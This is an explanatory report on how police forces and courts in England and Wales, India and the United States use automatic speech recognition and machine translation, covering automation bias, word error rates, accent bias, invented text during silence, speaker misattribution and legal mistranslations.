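# Over-reliance on AI transcription and translation in justice systems: automation bias and fair trials

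## Where automated transcripts and translations enter a case

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded or live speech into text. Machine translation software turns text or speech in one language into another, and the term now includes translation by large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Police forces, lawyers and courts have started to use both for work that typists, court reporters, interpreters and translators used to do. The resulting text can lead to an arrest, go before a jury as evidence or become the official record of a trial. Both make mistakes, and the harm a mistake does depends largely on who reads the text next and what they can check it against.

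If an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system drops one word from a suspect's statement "I did not do it", the denial reads as a confession. Lauren Harrington, a linguist at the University of York, gave almost exactly this example in *Written evidence (POL0002)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry into police transcription. In England and Wales, an officer then checks the transcript, prosecutors rely on it and a barrister may read it aloud to the jury. If the jury convicts, the appeal judges will read the statement on paper, years after anyone last heard it.

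### From the emergency call to the court file

The suspect may have said the same thing before the interview. If she rang the police, software may soon transcribe the call. The UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* (2026) includes £16.5 million for modernising contact with the public, part of it for AI that transcribes 999 (emergency) and 101 (non-emergency) calls. If she said it on the doorstep, an officer's body-worn camera may have recorded it. Harrington's research group sent freedom of information requests to all 43 territorial forces in England and Wales, and several replied that they were exploring automatic speech recognition (ASR) for both kinds of recording. Some systems for storing and sharing evidence already offer a transcript at the click of a button, but Harrington strongly advises against producing evidence this way.

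*Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a letter from the government whip Lord Katz to another peer, confirms that some police forces automatically convert interviews and footage into text for case files. A suspect's phone may also hold messages in a language that the investigators do not know. *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* mentions an early trial in which software translated a volume of data equal to half a million e-books, and the police arrested an organised crime gang as a result.

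Since 1 November 2025, every court in the Indian state of Kerala has had to record witness depositions primarily with Adalat AI, a speech-to-text tool, according to Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool* (2025). Previously, judges wrote depositions down, dictated them or had a court typist take them. The Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026) describes how India's Supreme Court publishes near real-time transcripts of oral argument in some cases, and how other software transcribes the orders judges dictate. The use of AI for judges' working notes is harder to track, but in the Thomson Reuters Institute's survey of US state courts, *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), one judge who had lost a clerk to funding cuts said that a combination of AI tools now transcribes the hearings and compares them with the law.

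Courts also translate forms, notices and reports for people who do not speak the court's language. The Superior Court in Orange County, California, built a translation tool on Microsoft's software and trained it on legal glossaries and court forms in Spanish and Vietnamese. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI-Assisted Translation in the Courts* describes a trial of the tool on educational material. Certified reviewers checked 113 translated sections. They passed 80% of the Spanish and 57% of the Vietnamese without changes, and found major errors in 3% and 4% respectively. Those errors affected only a few sections, but the educational material was easy to translate. The court planned to move on to juvenile court reports, which often exceed 100 pages, and then to translate people's own writing into English.

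### Who reads the text, and what they can check it against

Officers from the Metropolitan Police and Greater Manchester Police described how an interview transcript reaches court in the House of Lords Public Services Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), which witnesses and members had not yet had the chance to correct. A typist writes out the recording. The officer in the case, who runs the investigation, checks the typescript and gives the court a statement that it is accurate. The transcript goes to the Crown Prosecution Service and then to the defence, and the two sides agree which passages the court needs. At trial, the prosecution barrister and the officer usually read these aloud as question and answer. Both sides have access to the digital recording and the court can decide to play it, but the jury mostly hears the interview read by two people, neither of whom need have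 been there.

So several people could restore a missing "not", but the officers disagreed about how often they would. Detective Sergeant Ben Stephenson said that the officer in the case often did not conduct the interview and may see the transcript months or even years later, with no memory to check it against. Detective Inspector Richard Kempshall still regularly finds errors at court. He thinks review can entrench them, because once one person has misheard a phrase, everyone who reads along hears it too. This is an example of priming, in which reading or expecting certain words makes a listener hear them. Superintendent Mark Kenny had more faith in the process, since the defence can compare the transcript with the recording and object, and courts and prosecutors seldom complain about transcripts. But the lack of complaints is weak evidence, because there would also be few complaints if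 nobody compared the two.

The transcripts discussed so far were typed by people. An automated transcript can also affect a case without becoming evidence. Stephenson told the committee that officers in most of the Metropolitan Police may not use an ASR transcript as the formal interview record for trial, but may use it to write the summary that prosecutors use when advising on a charge. Kempshall thought the police had perhaps blurred two uses of a transcript, as a reference for navigating an interview and as evidence in court.

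Elsewhere in a case the readers are in very different positions.

| Text | Who reads it | What the reader can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency call or body-worn video | Investigators, then lawyers | The recording, if they open it |
| Suspect interview | Officer in the case, prosecutors, defence; jurors hear it read aloud | Officers and lawyers can play the recording; jurors usually do not hear it |
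| Translated phone messages | Investigators, then lawyers | The original messages, which most of these readers cannot understand |
| Witness testimony | Trial judge and parties, then appeal judges | Those at the trial heard the witness; the appeal judges did not |
| Judge's notes or dictated order | The judge; for an order, the parties too | The judge's own memory, and a recording if one exists |
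| Translated form, notice or judgment | A person who does not read the court's language | The original, which is no use to that person |

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking it oneself, even when contrary evidence is available. An officer who has the recording but believes a wrong transcript without listening shows this bias. A juror who believes the same transcript without access to the recording does not, because the juror has no way to check it. Over-reliance is the wider term and covers both cases. It means using an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, whether from trust or because no means of checking is available. Training might help the officer, but the juror needs the recording, and a detective with a translated message needs someone who speaks the original language.

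In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. An officer who listens again only to the three words the software highlighted as doubtful, for example, would not notice the missing "not". In a commission error, a person acts on the tool's wrong output. A detective who relied on that transcript might open the next interview by telling the suspect that she had already confessed.

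### What a fair trial needs from language

Legal rules vary between countries, but defendants need to understand the accusation and the evidence well enough to answer them. A defendant who reads the charge only in machine translation will base her defence on the translation, even if it is wrong.

The court also has to understand her denial as a denial, preferably with some trace of how she said it. Speaking about transcripts in general, Kempshall told the committee that reading an interview aloud often denies defendants the chance to have their words heard in their own voice. Kenny saw a reason for caution, because people in custody can come across far worse on video than on the page.

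If a trial goes wrong, someone has to be able to show it afterwards. Appeal judges were not at the trial, so an error in the record can hide the mistake that the appeal is about. The record can also be difficult to get. In England and Wales, a person who wants a transcript of a hearing must apply for it and generally pay a fee, as an MP explained in a Commons debate reproduced by Westminster Brief.

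### How far adoption has gone

Public figures for England and Wales are incomplete. In September 2025, a member of the House of Lords committee said that James Tompkinson, a forensic speech researcher, knew of five police forces that had begun to use automated transcription. The Metropolitan Police was running informal trials in its specialist crime command. Greater Manchester Police had looked at the technology and decided against it for interview transcripts, partly because of the region's accents. Interest has grown since, and the University of York's *Policy brief explores safe use of speech recognition in policing* (2026) reports new recommendations on how forces should manage the technology.

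In January 2026 the Home Office announced £115 million for Police.AI, a national centre that will test AI tools and make approved ones available to all 43 police forces (Science & Technology in Policing, *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker*, 2026). *Police Reform at a Glance*, from the security think tank RUSI, gives the funding period as three years. When the centre opened in June, the government put its funding at £75 million over three years and did not explain the lower figure. That money is part of a £140 million programme that also pays for facial recognition. Transcription and translation are only part of the centre's work. Katz listed translation among the functions it should improve, along with disclosure, CCTV review and the preparation of case files.

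American state courts have been slower to adopt AI officially. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025) surveyed 443 judges and court staff in March and April 2025. About 17% said their court used generative AI and another 17% said it planned to within a year, while 70% said their court did not allow staff to use AI tools for court business. The survey did not count transcription or translation separately, so it indicates only how courts approach AI in general. In the institute's 2026 survey, just over 10% reported that their court had built AI tools into its operations, but that survey had 116 respondents and asked a different question, so the lower figure does not show a decline. The great majority of those respondents already used AI in their own work in some way, mostly public tools such as ChatGPT, so a court's official position may be a poor guide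 to what its judges and clerks do.

India is much further along. The Supreme Court's translation software, SUVAS, translates English judgments into other Indian languages, and translations now exist in 18 of them. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, says committees of the Supreme Court and High Courts oversee quality. The Allahabad High Court alone had put 100,000 judgments online in Hindi by October 2026, according to LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (2026). Adalat AI says it reaches 4,000 courtrooms, a fifth of all district courts, and has formal partnerships in nine states, according to The Tribune's *Adalat AI highlights AI driven solutions in tackling court backlogs*. But a minister told parliament in July 2026 that Digital Courts 2.1, the platform that takes judges' dictation, was still in pilot testing, as the news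 agency IANS reported in *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026).

Kerala's depositions matter more to the fairness of a trial than the translated judgments, because a deposition is itself evidence. A bad translation of a judgment misinforms a reader, but the English original still stands. The courts in Kerala's Wayanad district are entirely paperless, and Rediff's *India's First Paperless District Court* (2026) describes judges there who also use AI to summarise the case file. These judges may be reading an AI summary of an AI transcript.

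### Why institutions adopt the tools

The most obvious reason to use automated transcription is to save time. Stephenson told the House of Lords committee that a police typist can need up to a day to transcribe 30 minutes of interview. Katz credited one transcription tool with saving investigators an estimated 33,000 hours, though the letter included no error rate. In India, a speaker for Adalat AI told The Tribune that a court using the tool could record six to eight pre-trial statements a day, up from two. That figure comes from the developer, but an increase is believable because the older method, as described by the Indian news site ThePrint, involved dictation to a typist followed by several rounds of corrections.

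The people who did this work are also getting scarce. Greater Manchester Police last recruited typists more than a decade ago. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's 2025 American survey, 68% of respondents had seen staff shortages in the past year. Judge Zayas told Thomson Reuters that there were not enough people to hire for transcription and translation. Certified interpreters are in short supply too, particularly for less common languages, and human translation is slow and expensive. Orange County responded by pairing the software with certified reviewers. The State Justice Institute, which supports American state courts, credits the combination with better accuracy, lower costs and faster cases.

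Court reporters are skeptical of speech-to-text in the courts. Their national association backs a bill in Congress that would give a 15-member task force 18 months to study it, according to FedScoop's *US courts would study AI speech-to-text under bipartisan, bicameral bill* (2026). The association's members stand to lose work, which is a reason to read its warnings with care. But its president also said that a system being tested in her local Kansas courthouse had already had outages, and that a witness whose words the system missed might have to testify again about something distressing.

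Short staffing also affects the checking of AI transcripts. Kempshall's specialist crime unit can spare officers to go over the errors in them, which he told the committee was a luxury compared with the wider force. Stephenson, whose background is in burglary, robbery and other volume crime, said that officers there carry so many cases that they struggle to do everything a trial requires.

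## How speech recognition gets words and speakers wrong

An officer with no time to play the recording can only catch errors that look wrong on the page. In one of Harrington's examples, a system turned "Touch wood we'll be alright" into "Touch wood with we alright", an error most readers would notice. But the way ASR software chooses words also produces errors that read like ordinary English.

### From sound to text

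Until recently most systems had two main parts, as Harrington's *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews* (2023) explains. An acoustic model estimated how well the sound matched a possible string of words. A language model, trained on large amounts of text, estimated how likely that string was to occur in speech at all. The system combined the two and printed the string with the highest score:

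score = P(sound, given these words) × P(these words)

Suppose a recording matches phrase A twice as well as phrase B, but B is ten times as common. B then scores five times as high, and the system prints B even if the speaker said A. Favoring common phrases usually helps, because people say them more often than rare ones.

Newer systems use a neural network that learns both jobs together. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 and anyone can download, works roughly like this:

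1. The software takes 30 seconds of audio at a time and measures the energy in 80 or 128 frequency bands from moment to moment.
2. An encoder converts these measurements into numbers that represent the speech sounds.
3. A decoder gives every possible next piece of text a probability, based on the encoded sound and the text so far.
4. The software adds a likely piece, often simply the likeliest, and repeats step 3 until the decoder produces a stop signal.

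Whisper's decoder learned from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio which words tend to follow others, and the system has no separate language model. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compares Whisper with newer systems, including Qwen3-ASR, that use a large language model as the decoder.

Knowledge of language seems to make these systems much more accurate. In the same tests, the larger version of Qwen3-ASR got about 5% of the words wrong, while an older system with no language model got about 32% wrong on the same sentences, although the two were also trained on different recordings. Knowledge of language also changes the kind of errors that remain. When the researchers blanked out parts of the audio, the older system filled the gaps mostly with phonetic garble. Qwen3-ASR added far fewer words than Whisper did, and nearly all the words it added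 were grammatical filler or plausible content.

Harrington gives an example from ordinary speech in which a speaker broke off one sentence and began another: "He does a cooki- he does cooking now." The transcript read "He does a cookie. He is cooking now." The fragment "cooki-" had become "cookie", a common word that sounds almost the same, and the false start had become a complete sentence.

### What word error rate leaves out

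Developers usually report accuracy as word error rate. They line up the automatic transcript with a correct one and count the substitutions (S), where one word replaces another, the deletions (D), where a spoken word is missing, and the insertions (I), where the transcript has an extra word. They then divide by N, the number of words actually spoken:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If a transcript records "I did not do it" as "I did do it", it omits one of five words, so the word error rate is 20%. If that is the only error in a 1,000-word interview, the rate is 0.1%, and a supplier could truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy even though the transcript turns a denial into a confession.

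Word error rate is still useful for following general progress. On Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations, it fell from about 78% in 1993 to 5% in 2021, according to Harrington's 2023 study. But it gives every word the same weight. Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues tested Amazon's system on two cases in *Better Transcription of UK Supreme Court Hearings* (2022). The system turned "my lady", a form of address for a judge, into "melody". That counts as two errors, a substitution and a deletion, while losing the "not" from a denial counts as one. The system also turned "financial order" into "five natural", which is again two errors. A lawyer would guess at once that "melody" meant "my lady", but might never recover "financial order" from "five natural". The average error rate was about 12%, and a court could not tell from that figure alone which kind of error it had.

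The problem is the same in French. Garneau and Bolduc (2024), in *The State of Commercial Automatic French Legal Speech Recognition Systems*, measured error rates of 15–18% on legal speech from Quebec. They point out that replacing "présente" with its plural "présentes", which sounds identical, raises the error rate as much as replacing it with "avocat" (lawyer).

Researchers also tidy up both texts before they compare them. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a test of AI models on police footage, removes punctuation and skips the hardest audio, which the reference transcript marks as unintelligible. An officer's question "You hit him?" and the statement "You hit him." would therefore count as identical. Word error rate also does not measure whether words are attributed to the right speaker, so a transcript could attribute all of the suspect's words to the officer and still have an error rate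 of 0%.

### How often errors change the meaning

A meaning-changing error alters what a speaker seems to have said, not just the spelling or format of the transcript. In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley tried to count such errors. They used recorded interviews with 13 male Punjabi English speakers, aged 19 to 29, from Bradford and Leicester. They cut each recording to at most five minutes of one voice and transcribed it with CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed for verbatim transcripts. The word error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors were substitutions.

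The researchers then judged by hand whether each substituted word made sense in context, whether it changed the meaning considerably, and how similar it sounded to the right word. In 32.4% of substitutions, the wrong word changed the meaning and still made sense. The claim that about a third of errors may change the meaning comes from this figure, but the figure covers only substitutions. These cases make up closer to a fifth of all errors.

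Even a fifth works out at about two plausible, meaning-changing errors in every 100 words, or 80 in a 4,000-word interview. That count excludes deletions, such as a missing "not". Nearly two thirds of these errors sounded like the word they replaced, so a person checking against the recording might not notice them, and experiments discussed later suggest that people often don't. The sample was small, and the researchers made the judgements about meaning themselves. But a real police interview has several voices and would probably be harder to transcribe than these recordings.

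### Accent and dialect

Harrington's 2023 study compared speakers of West Yorkshire English with speakers of Standard Southern British English, using systems from Amazon, Google and Rev. Accent did not significantly predict the word error rate, but the systems made more of the potentially damaging errors on West Yorkshire speech. A police force that compared only the error rates would therefore have concluded that accent hardly mattered. Some errors were obvious, as when one system turned "it's a bit cut and chop with staff" into "it's bitter cutting chocolate stuff", but a reader could easily miss the change from "muddy" to "moody".

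A 2020 US study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems on Black and white speakers. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) notes that the gap remained when both groups said identical phrases, suggesting that it came from how the systems handled pronunciation rather than from differences in vocabulary or grammar.

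Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, looked for the speech sounds behind racial gaps in error rates. They tested 2022 versions of four commercial systems on speakers from the Pacific Northwest. The average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, and above 20% for Mexican American and Yakama (Native American) speakers. Vowel differences, such as whether a speaker pronounces "cot" and "caught" alike, caused many of the errors for African American speakers. Each group had only four people, all reading from word lists, so the study is better evidence about vowels than about the size of the gaps.

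Newer models make fewer errors for everyone, but they have not closed the gap. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine models on recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences, and all nine had their highest error rate on Black speakers. They also compared accents using a different collection of read sentences. The table gives word error rates for four of the models.

| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | US accent | Indian accent |
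|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 19.0% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 10.6% | 12.9% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% |

Of the four systems, Qwen3-ASR has the lowest error rate for Black speakers but also the largest relative gap between Black and white speakers, because it improved even more for white speakers. It would still serve a Black suspect better than Whisper, whose gap is small mainly because it does worse with white speakers. So a buyer needs to see each group's error rate as well as the ratio between them.

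A bigger model can also be less accurate. On Indian-accented speech, Whisper's large version had an error rate of 19.0%, against 13.2% for the medium-sized one. The large version inserted almost ten extra words per 100 spoken, compared with about one for American accents. Most of these were repetitions or grammatical filler, but roughly a tenth changed the meaning. For example, it transcribed "Perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

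All of these recent comparisons use speech read aloud, which is easier to transcribe than conversation. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, measured an error rate of 3.5% for Whisper-large-v3 on English audiobook recordings and 31.8% on real Malaysian speech, in which a sentence may switch between Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil. Dialect also causes problems for human court reporters, and a later section compares them with speech recognition.

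### Mumbled, fast and overlapping speech

Average results for a group can hide large differences between its members. In another study that Harrington described to the House of Lords committee, speaking rate and voice quality affected Whisper's accuracy. Its error rate was 30% for one man who mumbled, even though the speakers had similar social and linguistic backgrounds. A police force that tested a system on local accents and found the average accuracy acceptable could still get very poor transcripts for some suspects.

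Interruptions cause even more errors. Harrington has seen ASR systems leave out overlapping speech that a human listener could hear easily, along with the sentences next to it. *MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of overlap on seven current systems, using about 33 hours of meetings, dinner parties, films and other conversations, mostly in Chinese and English. It compared uninterrupted speech with speech from the same recordings where someone else was talking for at least half the time. Overlap raised the rate of wrong, missing or extra words by 27 to 39 percentage points, depending on the system.

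The recordings were not police interviews, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult ones. Police interviews should have less overlapping speech than a dinner party, because people take turns asking and answering questions. But when a suspect denies something while the officer is still putting it to him, that argument may be the part both sides want to read in court.

### Distance, police radio and indistinct audio

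The officer wears the camera, so the other person may be speaking from across a room or a street. Harrington expects that important spoken evidence will often come from far from the microphone, and recommends extreme caution with this kind of body-worn camera footage.

Distance makes a voice quieter and adds echo and background noise. Ginjala and colleagues artificially added echo and noise to their recordings of read sentences. A strong echo raised the error rate of the best system, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, from 4.7% to only 5.0%, and noise as loud as the voice raised it to 7.4%. Blanking out 30% of the audio raised it to 34%.

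Real police audio is far harder to transcribe than these tests suggest. In *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026) compared automatic and human transcripts of 25,893 Baltimore police radio recordings. Whisper-large-v2 had an average error rate of 48%, the newer Whisper-large-v3 had 60%, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had 68%. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had done best on noisy read sentences, so those results would have been a poor guide to its accuracy on police radio.

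Whisper also often missed "10", "4" and "9", which are parts of the number codes that American officers use on the radio, such as "10-31" for a crime in progress, and "Adam", which stands for the letter A. These words were still among the most frequently missed after the researchers trained the model further on Baltimore recordings. In early experiments reported in *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training on a different city's recordings could make a system worse, so one force cannot simply borrow another's model.

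Some recordings, including many from hidden devices, are so poor that listeners cannot follow them without a transcript. Forensic specialists call this indistinct audio. The main tests published in detail are from 2022. In one, which Harrington's 2023 study summarises, researchers gave 12 commercial services a phone recording of five people talking in a busy restaurant. The transcripts made little sense and left out large parts of the conversation. The researchers then picked out 19 relatively clear utterances with only one speaker, and even there the best service matched only 70% of the words on average. One system changed "That would have to be huge" to "that was absolutely huge", which turned a possibility into a past event. Another changed "dragon curry" to "drug coverage", which might mislead a detective into thinking the speakers had mentioned drugs.

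In a separate test on a band rehearsal, one service produced only three different words ("yes", "yeah" and "okay") and another labelled the instruments as speech. Systems have improved since then, but Harrington, in evidence to the Lords that also cites a 2024 study of newer systems, still found no place for ASR in transcribing poor-quality forensic recordings. ASR is also hard to test on real cases, because word error rate is measured against a correct transcript, and nobody may know what was said in a truly indistinct recording.

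### Text invented during silence

A transcript should be blank where a suspect doesn't answer a question or a body-worn camera records for minutes while nobody speaks. To leave it blank, Whisper's decoder has to produce its stop signal immediately, and Zolkepli argues that the decoder is worst at this because it was trained to produce fluent text. When there is little or no speech, the software relies on language patterns it learned in training and prints a phrase such as "thank you for watching". In an interview transcript, an invented sentence after a question would look like the suspect's answer.

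This problem became widely known in 2024, when Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 recordings from a collection of speech by people with aphasia. Aphasia is a language disorder that can cause long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. About 38% of these invented passages were harmful, such as by describing violence or giving the speaker a false connection to someone. Invented passages were more common for speakers with longer pauses.

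Tests on audio with no speech give much higher rates. Zolkepli found that Whisper-large-v3 printed words for 62% of clips of room noise and 97% of clips of music. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 87% for a different set of sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues that found 40%. The studies used different sounds and different counting rules (some count a lone full stop as invented text), so no single figure describes the model.

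Newer systems do this less often. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three recent systems, including Qwen3-ASR, produced text for 25–29% of recordings that should have produced none. The paper's own model did so for 4.5%. General-purpose AI models can have the same fault. In *HalluAudio* (2026), researchers asked several models what the speaker said in a recording with no intelligible speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that a woman had asked about a movie, and GPT-4o Audio Preview produced a sentence about university tuition costs. The question implied that someone had spoken, which may have contributed to the false answers, but police might well ask the same question.

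These rates seem to conflict with *NIM4-ASR* (2026), where most recent systems invented text in well under 1% of samples. The recordings probably explain the difference, because standard test collections consist of speech with the gaps cut out. Zolkepli reports that Whisper failed on 0.4% of clips from a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos whose makers had trimmed them to the speech, but on 55% of untrimmed YouTube clips. A police recording with its pauses left in is closer to the untrimmed clips, so a supplier's figures from standard tests may be a poor guide to how a system will perform on it.

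Many developers reduce invented text by putting a detector in front of the system that passes on only the stretches with a voice in them, or by blocking phrases that the model is known to invent. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal signals and cut the rate of invented text from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. Developers can also train the model on noise, but this can make it delete real speech. In Zolkepli's tests, one Malaysian version of Whisper printed words for only 17% of the room-noise clips, but it also produced nothing for 58% of clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase, so it could leave a suspect's "no, no, no" out of the transcript. Zolkepli got better results by training on both noise and recordings of people really saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best version printed words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips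 and recovered more of the genuine phrases than the original did.

Whisper remains important despite the newer models. Zolkepli counted about 4.6 million downloads a month of its large version from the main public site for AI models, roughly eight times as many as for its nearest open rival. People may also use Whisper without knowing it. In 2024, Garneau and Bolduc suspected that the transcription feature in Microsoft Word, a program that many court stenographers use, ran on Whisper, but Microsoft had not said whether it did.

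### Who said what

Transcription software also has to assign each stretch of speech to the right person, a step called diarization. Typically, it divides the recording where the voice seems to change, calculates a numerical voiceprint for each piece, and groups similar pieces under labels such as "Speaker 1". Many services do this separately from recognising the words, then match the two by time. If a boundary is slightly off, a short answer such as "yes" can be attributed to the person who asked the question.

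Overlapping speech also makes attribution less accurate. He and colleagues found that the seven systems detected somebody talking in 71–93% of overlapping speech, but attributed only 31–63% of it to the right person. Even without overlap, the more alike two voices sounded, the more often the systems confused them. Poor sound quality mostly affected the words and had little effect on attribution, so a transcript that looks clean may still have the wrong names beside the words.

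Some measures count a correct word as an error if it appears under the wrong speaker. Counted this way, the error rate of Doubao-ASR 2.0, a commercial system in the same study, rose from 38% to 55%. The best system stayed at about 22%, so the problem varies a lot between products.

An investigation may also involve several recordings of the same people. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested whether systems could consistently identify each speaker across recordings made with a single distant microphone in offices and homes. The best system had an average error rate of 47% and the next best had 55%. The best system was the researchers' own product, so the ranking needs some caution, but they had no obvious reason to overstate its error rate.

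Automatic transcripts of police footage have the same weakness. *AI vs. human transcription* compared automatic and human-edited transcripts of 176 body-worn camera videos, about 23 hours in all, from a large American police department. The automatic transcripts captured much of the wording but were noticeably worse at identifying speakers, especially when several people were present. The paper concludes that they are suitable for searching large amounts of footage but should not replace human transcripts where it matters who said something. Who said something nearly always matters in a criminal case, and misattributed speech has already featured in an appeal in Indiana, described in a later section.

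## How machine translation goes wrong and why readers miss it

A lawyer who doubts an automatic transcript can check it against the recording. If she does not know the speaker's language, she can judge a translation only by how it reads. It will usually read well, because translation software is now very good at producing natural sentences, even when it mistranslates what was said.

### How the software produces a translation

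Current systems write a translation much as Whisper writes a transcript, one likely piece at a time, but they start from text instead of sound. In a system built only for translation, an encoder converts the source text into numbers and adjusts them to fit the context, so that "bank" next to "river" ends up different from "bank" next to "loan". A decoder then writes the translation. The probability of the whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words:

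P(translation, given source) = P(word 1, given source) × P(word 2, given source and word 1) × P(word 3, given source and words 1–2) × …

A large language model does the same with a single network. The user's instruction and the source text form the start of a document, and the model continues it. Unlike a system that translates one sentence at a time, it can therefore use earlier messages or a note that the text is a court order.

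Translation software chooses each word using the words it has already written, which keep the grammar smooth, and the source, which is supposed to keep the meaning right. If the source contains a rare or ambiguous word, the software must still produce something, and it tends to choose what would usually come next. It does not compare the finished translation with the original.

Older systems stitched together translated phrases, and the result was often clumsy enough to warn the reader. Neural systems wrote more naturally, but on an unfamiliar subject, or with too little training data, they could produce a fluent sentence that had nothing to do with the original (Martindale and Carpuat, *Fluency Over Adequacy*, 2018).

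### Fluency and adequacy

Translation researchers distinguish fluency, which is how naturally a translation reads, from adequacy, which is how much of the original meaning it keeps. If a suspect says "Yo no lo hice" ("I did not do it"), a system might produce "I not did it", which is adequate but not fluent, or "I did it", which is fluent but says the opposite. A reader who knows no Spanish would probably prefer the second.

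Martindale and Carpuat call a fluent but inadequate translation misleading. They counted 434 such translations among 43,911 passages from a 2016 competition between translation systems, or about 1%. At that rate, translating 10,000 foreign-language messages from a phone would produce about 100 misleading translations. Systems have improved since 2016, but the competition used news articles, which are easier to translate than text messages.

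### The errors that matter in law

Many legal words also have an everyday meaning, which is far more common in the text that translation systems learn from. Cristina Llop, a legal expert, reviewed live translations between legal staff and the people they were helping. According to the Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI, Machine Translation, and Access to Justice*, a summary of her 2025 talk, the software often translated "trial" as "test" and turned a charge of battery into something about being loaded with batteries. Most readers would notice something wrong there, but they might not notice when "warrant" became "court order", which makes sense but sounds much less serious.

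Glossaries only partly solve this problem. One legal organisation set its software to translate "address" as "mailing address", and the software then did so even when a clerk asked what issue the person wanted to address. A glossary entry for "will", the legal document, interfered with sentences such as "I will send you this form". Llop's team had more success training a system on over 8,000 expert translations of legal text, but that system began to write "petition" where it should have written "form".

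Software can also merge two legal terms into one. Elsayed (2025), in *When machines meet gavel*, studied Google's Arabic translation of Egypt's oral argument at the International Court of Justice in 2024. The speaker argued that in 1967 international law recognised neither preemptive self-defence (against an attack that is about to happen) nor preventive self-defence (against one that may come later). The Arabic used one word for both "preemptive" and "preventive", and another for both "siege" and "blockade". Large language models can also invent legal terms. *TransLaw* (2025), a study of Hong Kong judgments, cites a test on Swiss legal texts in which models did this and chose inappropriate legal words, and it reports that the Swiss researchers found the results unsatisfactory.

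Negation errors are especially dangerous because the wrong sentence reads as naturally as the right one. Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, describe a test of hospital discharge instructions. The English instruction was to hold a kidney medicine, meaning stop taking it, until speaking to the doctor, but Google translated it into Chinese as an instruction to keep taking it. A bail condition could be reversed in the same way. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the answers "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" became identical in a Slovenian version of a set of exam questions.

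Sometimes the original leaves out information that the other language requires. The Spanish "me maltrata" can mean "he mistreats me" or "she mistreats me". Llop found that the software defaulted to "he mistreats me", which could distort the evidence in a domestic violence case. "Su" can mean "his", "her", "their" or "your", and in some restraining order cases it became unclear who was accusing whom. Even after one message mentioned "my wife", the software might call her "he" in the next.

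Systems also fill such gaps with stereotypes. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert et al., 2025) compared 22 systems that translate speech. Most were less accurate when a sentence went against a stereotype, for example by describing a developer who was a woman. Systems that used Tower+, a language model specialised for translation, showed almost no such bias, so buyers can avoid much of this problem through their choice of system.

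Tense causes similar trouble. Mandarin verbs do not change for tense, so software translating a complaint into English may have to guess between "he hits me" and "he hit me". Spanish verbs do change, but software can still get the tense wrong. For an experiment described below, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected faulty translations from models such as GPT-4, sometimes altering the Spanish to provoke mistakes. In one example from their paper, *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, "Subí al tercer piso" ("I went up to the third floor") became "Take it to the third floor". If a suspect had written that message, her account of her own movements would read as an order to an accomplice.

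Names in machine translations are less reliable than the smooth text suggests. In tests on speeches from the European Parliament, Papi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced only 66% of names of people, places and organisations exactly as in the reference translation. This measure is strict because it counts acceptable alternatives as errors, but a detective who searches translated messages for one spelling of a name will also miss any that use another.

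Quantities can change too. In a Danish translation of a law exam question, a plot of 200 acres later became 200 hectares, about two and a half times as large. Dates can be misread even when the software copies them exactly, since 03/04/2026 is March 4 to an American and April 3 to most Europeans.

Software often translates idioms and slang word for word. When Egypt's lawyer said that the court refuses to "second guess" a decision of the General Assembly, the Arabic translation referred to a second act of guessing. Police have also relied on mistranslations of everyday phrases. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". In an American traffic stop described in a later section, an officer's request to search a car came out as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?"

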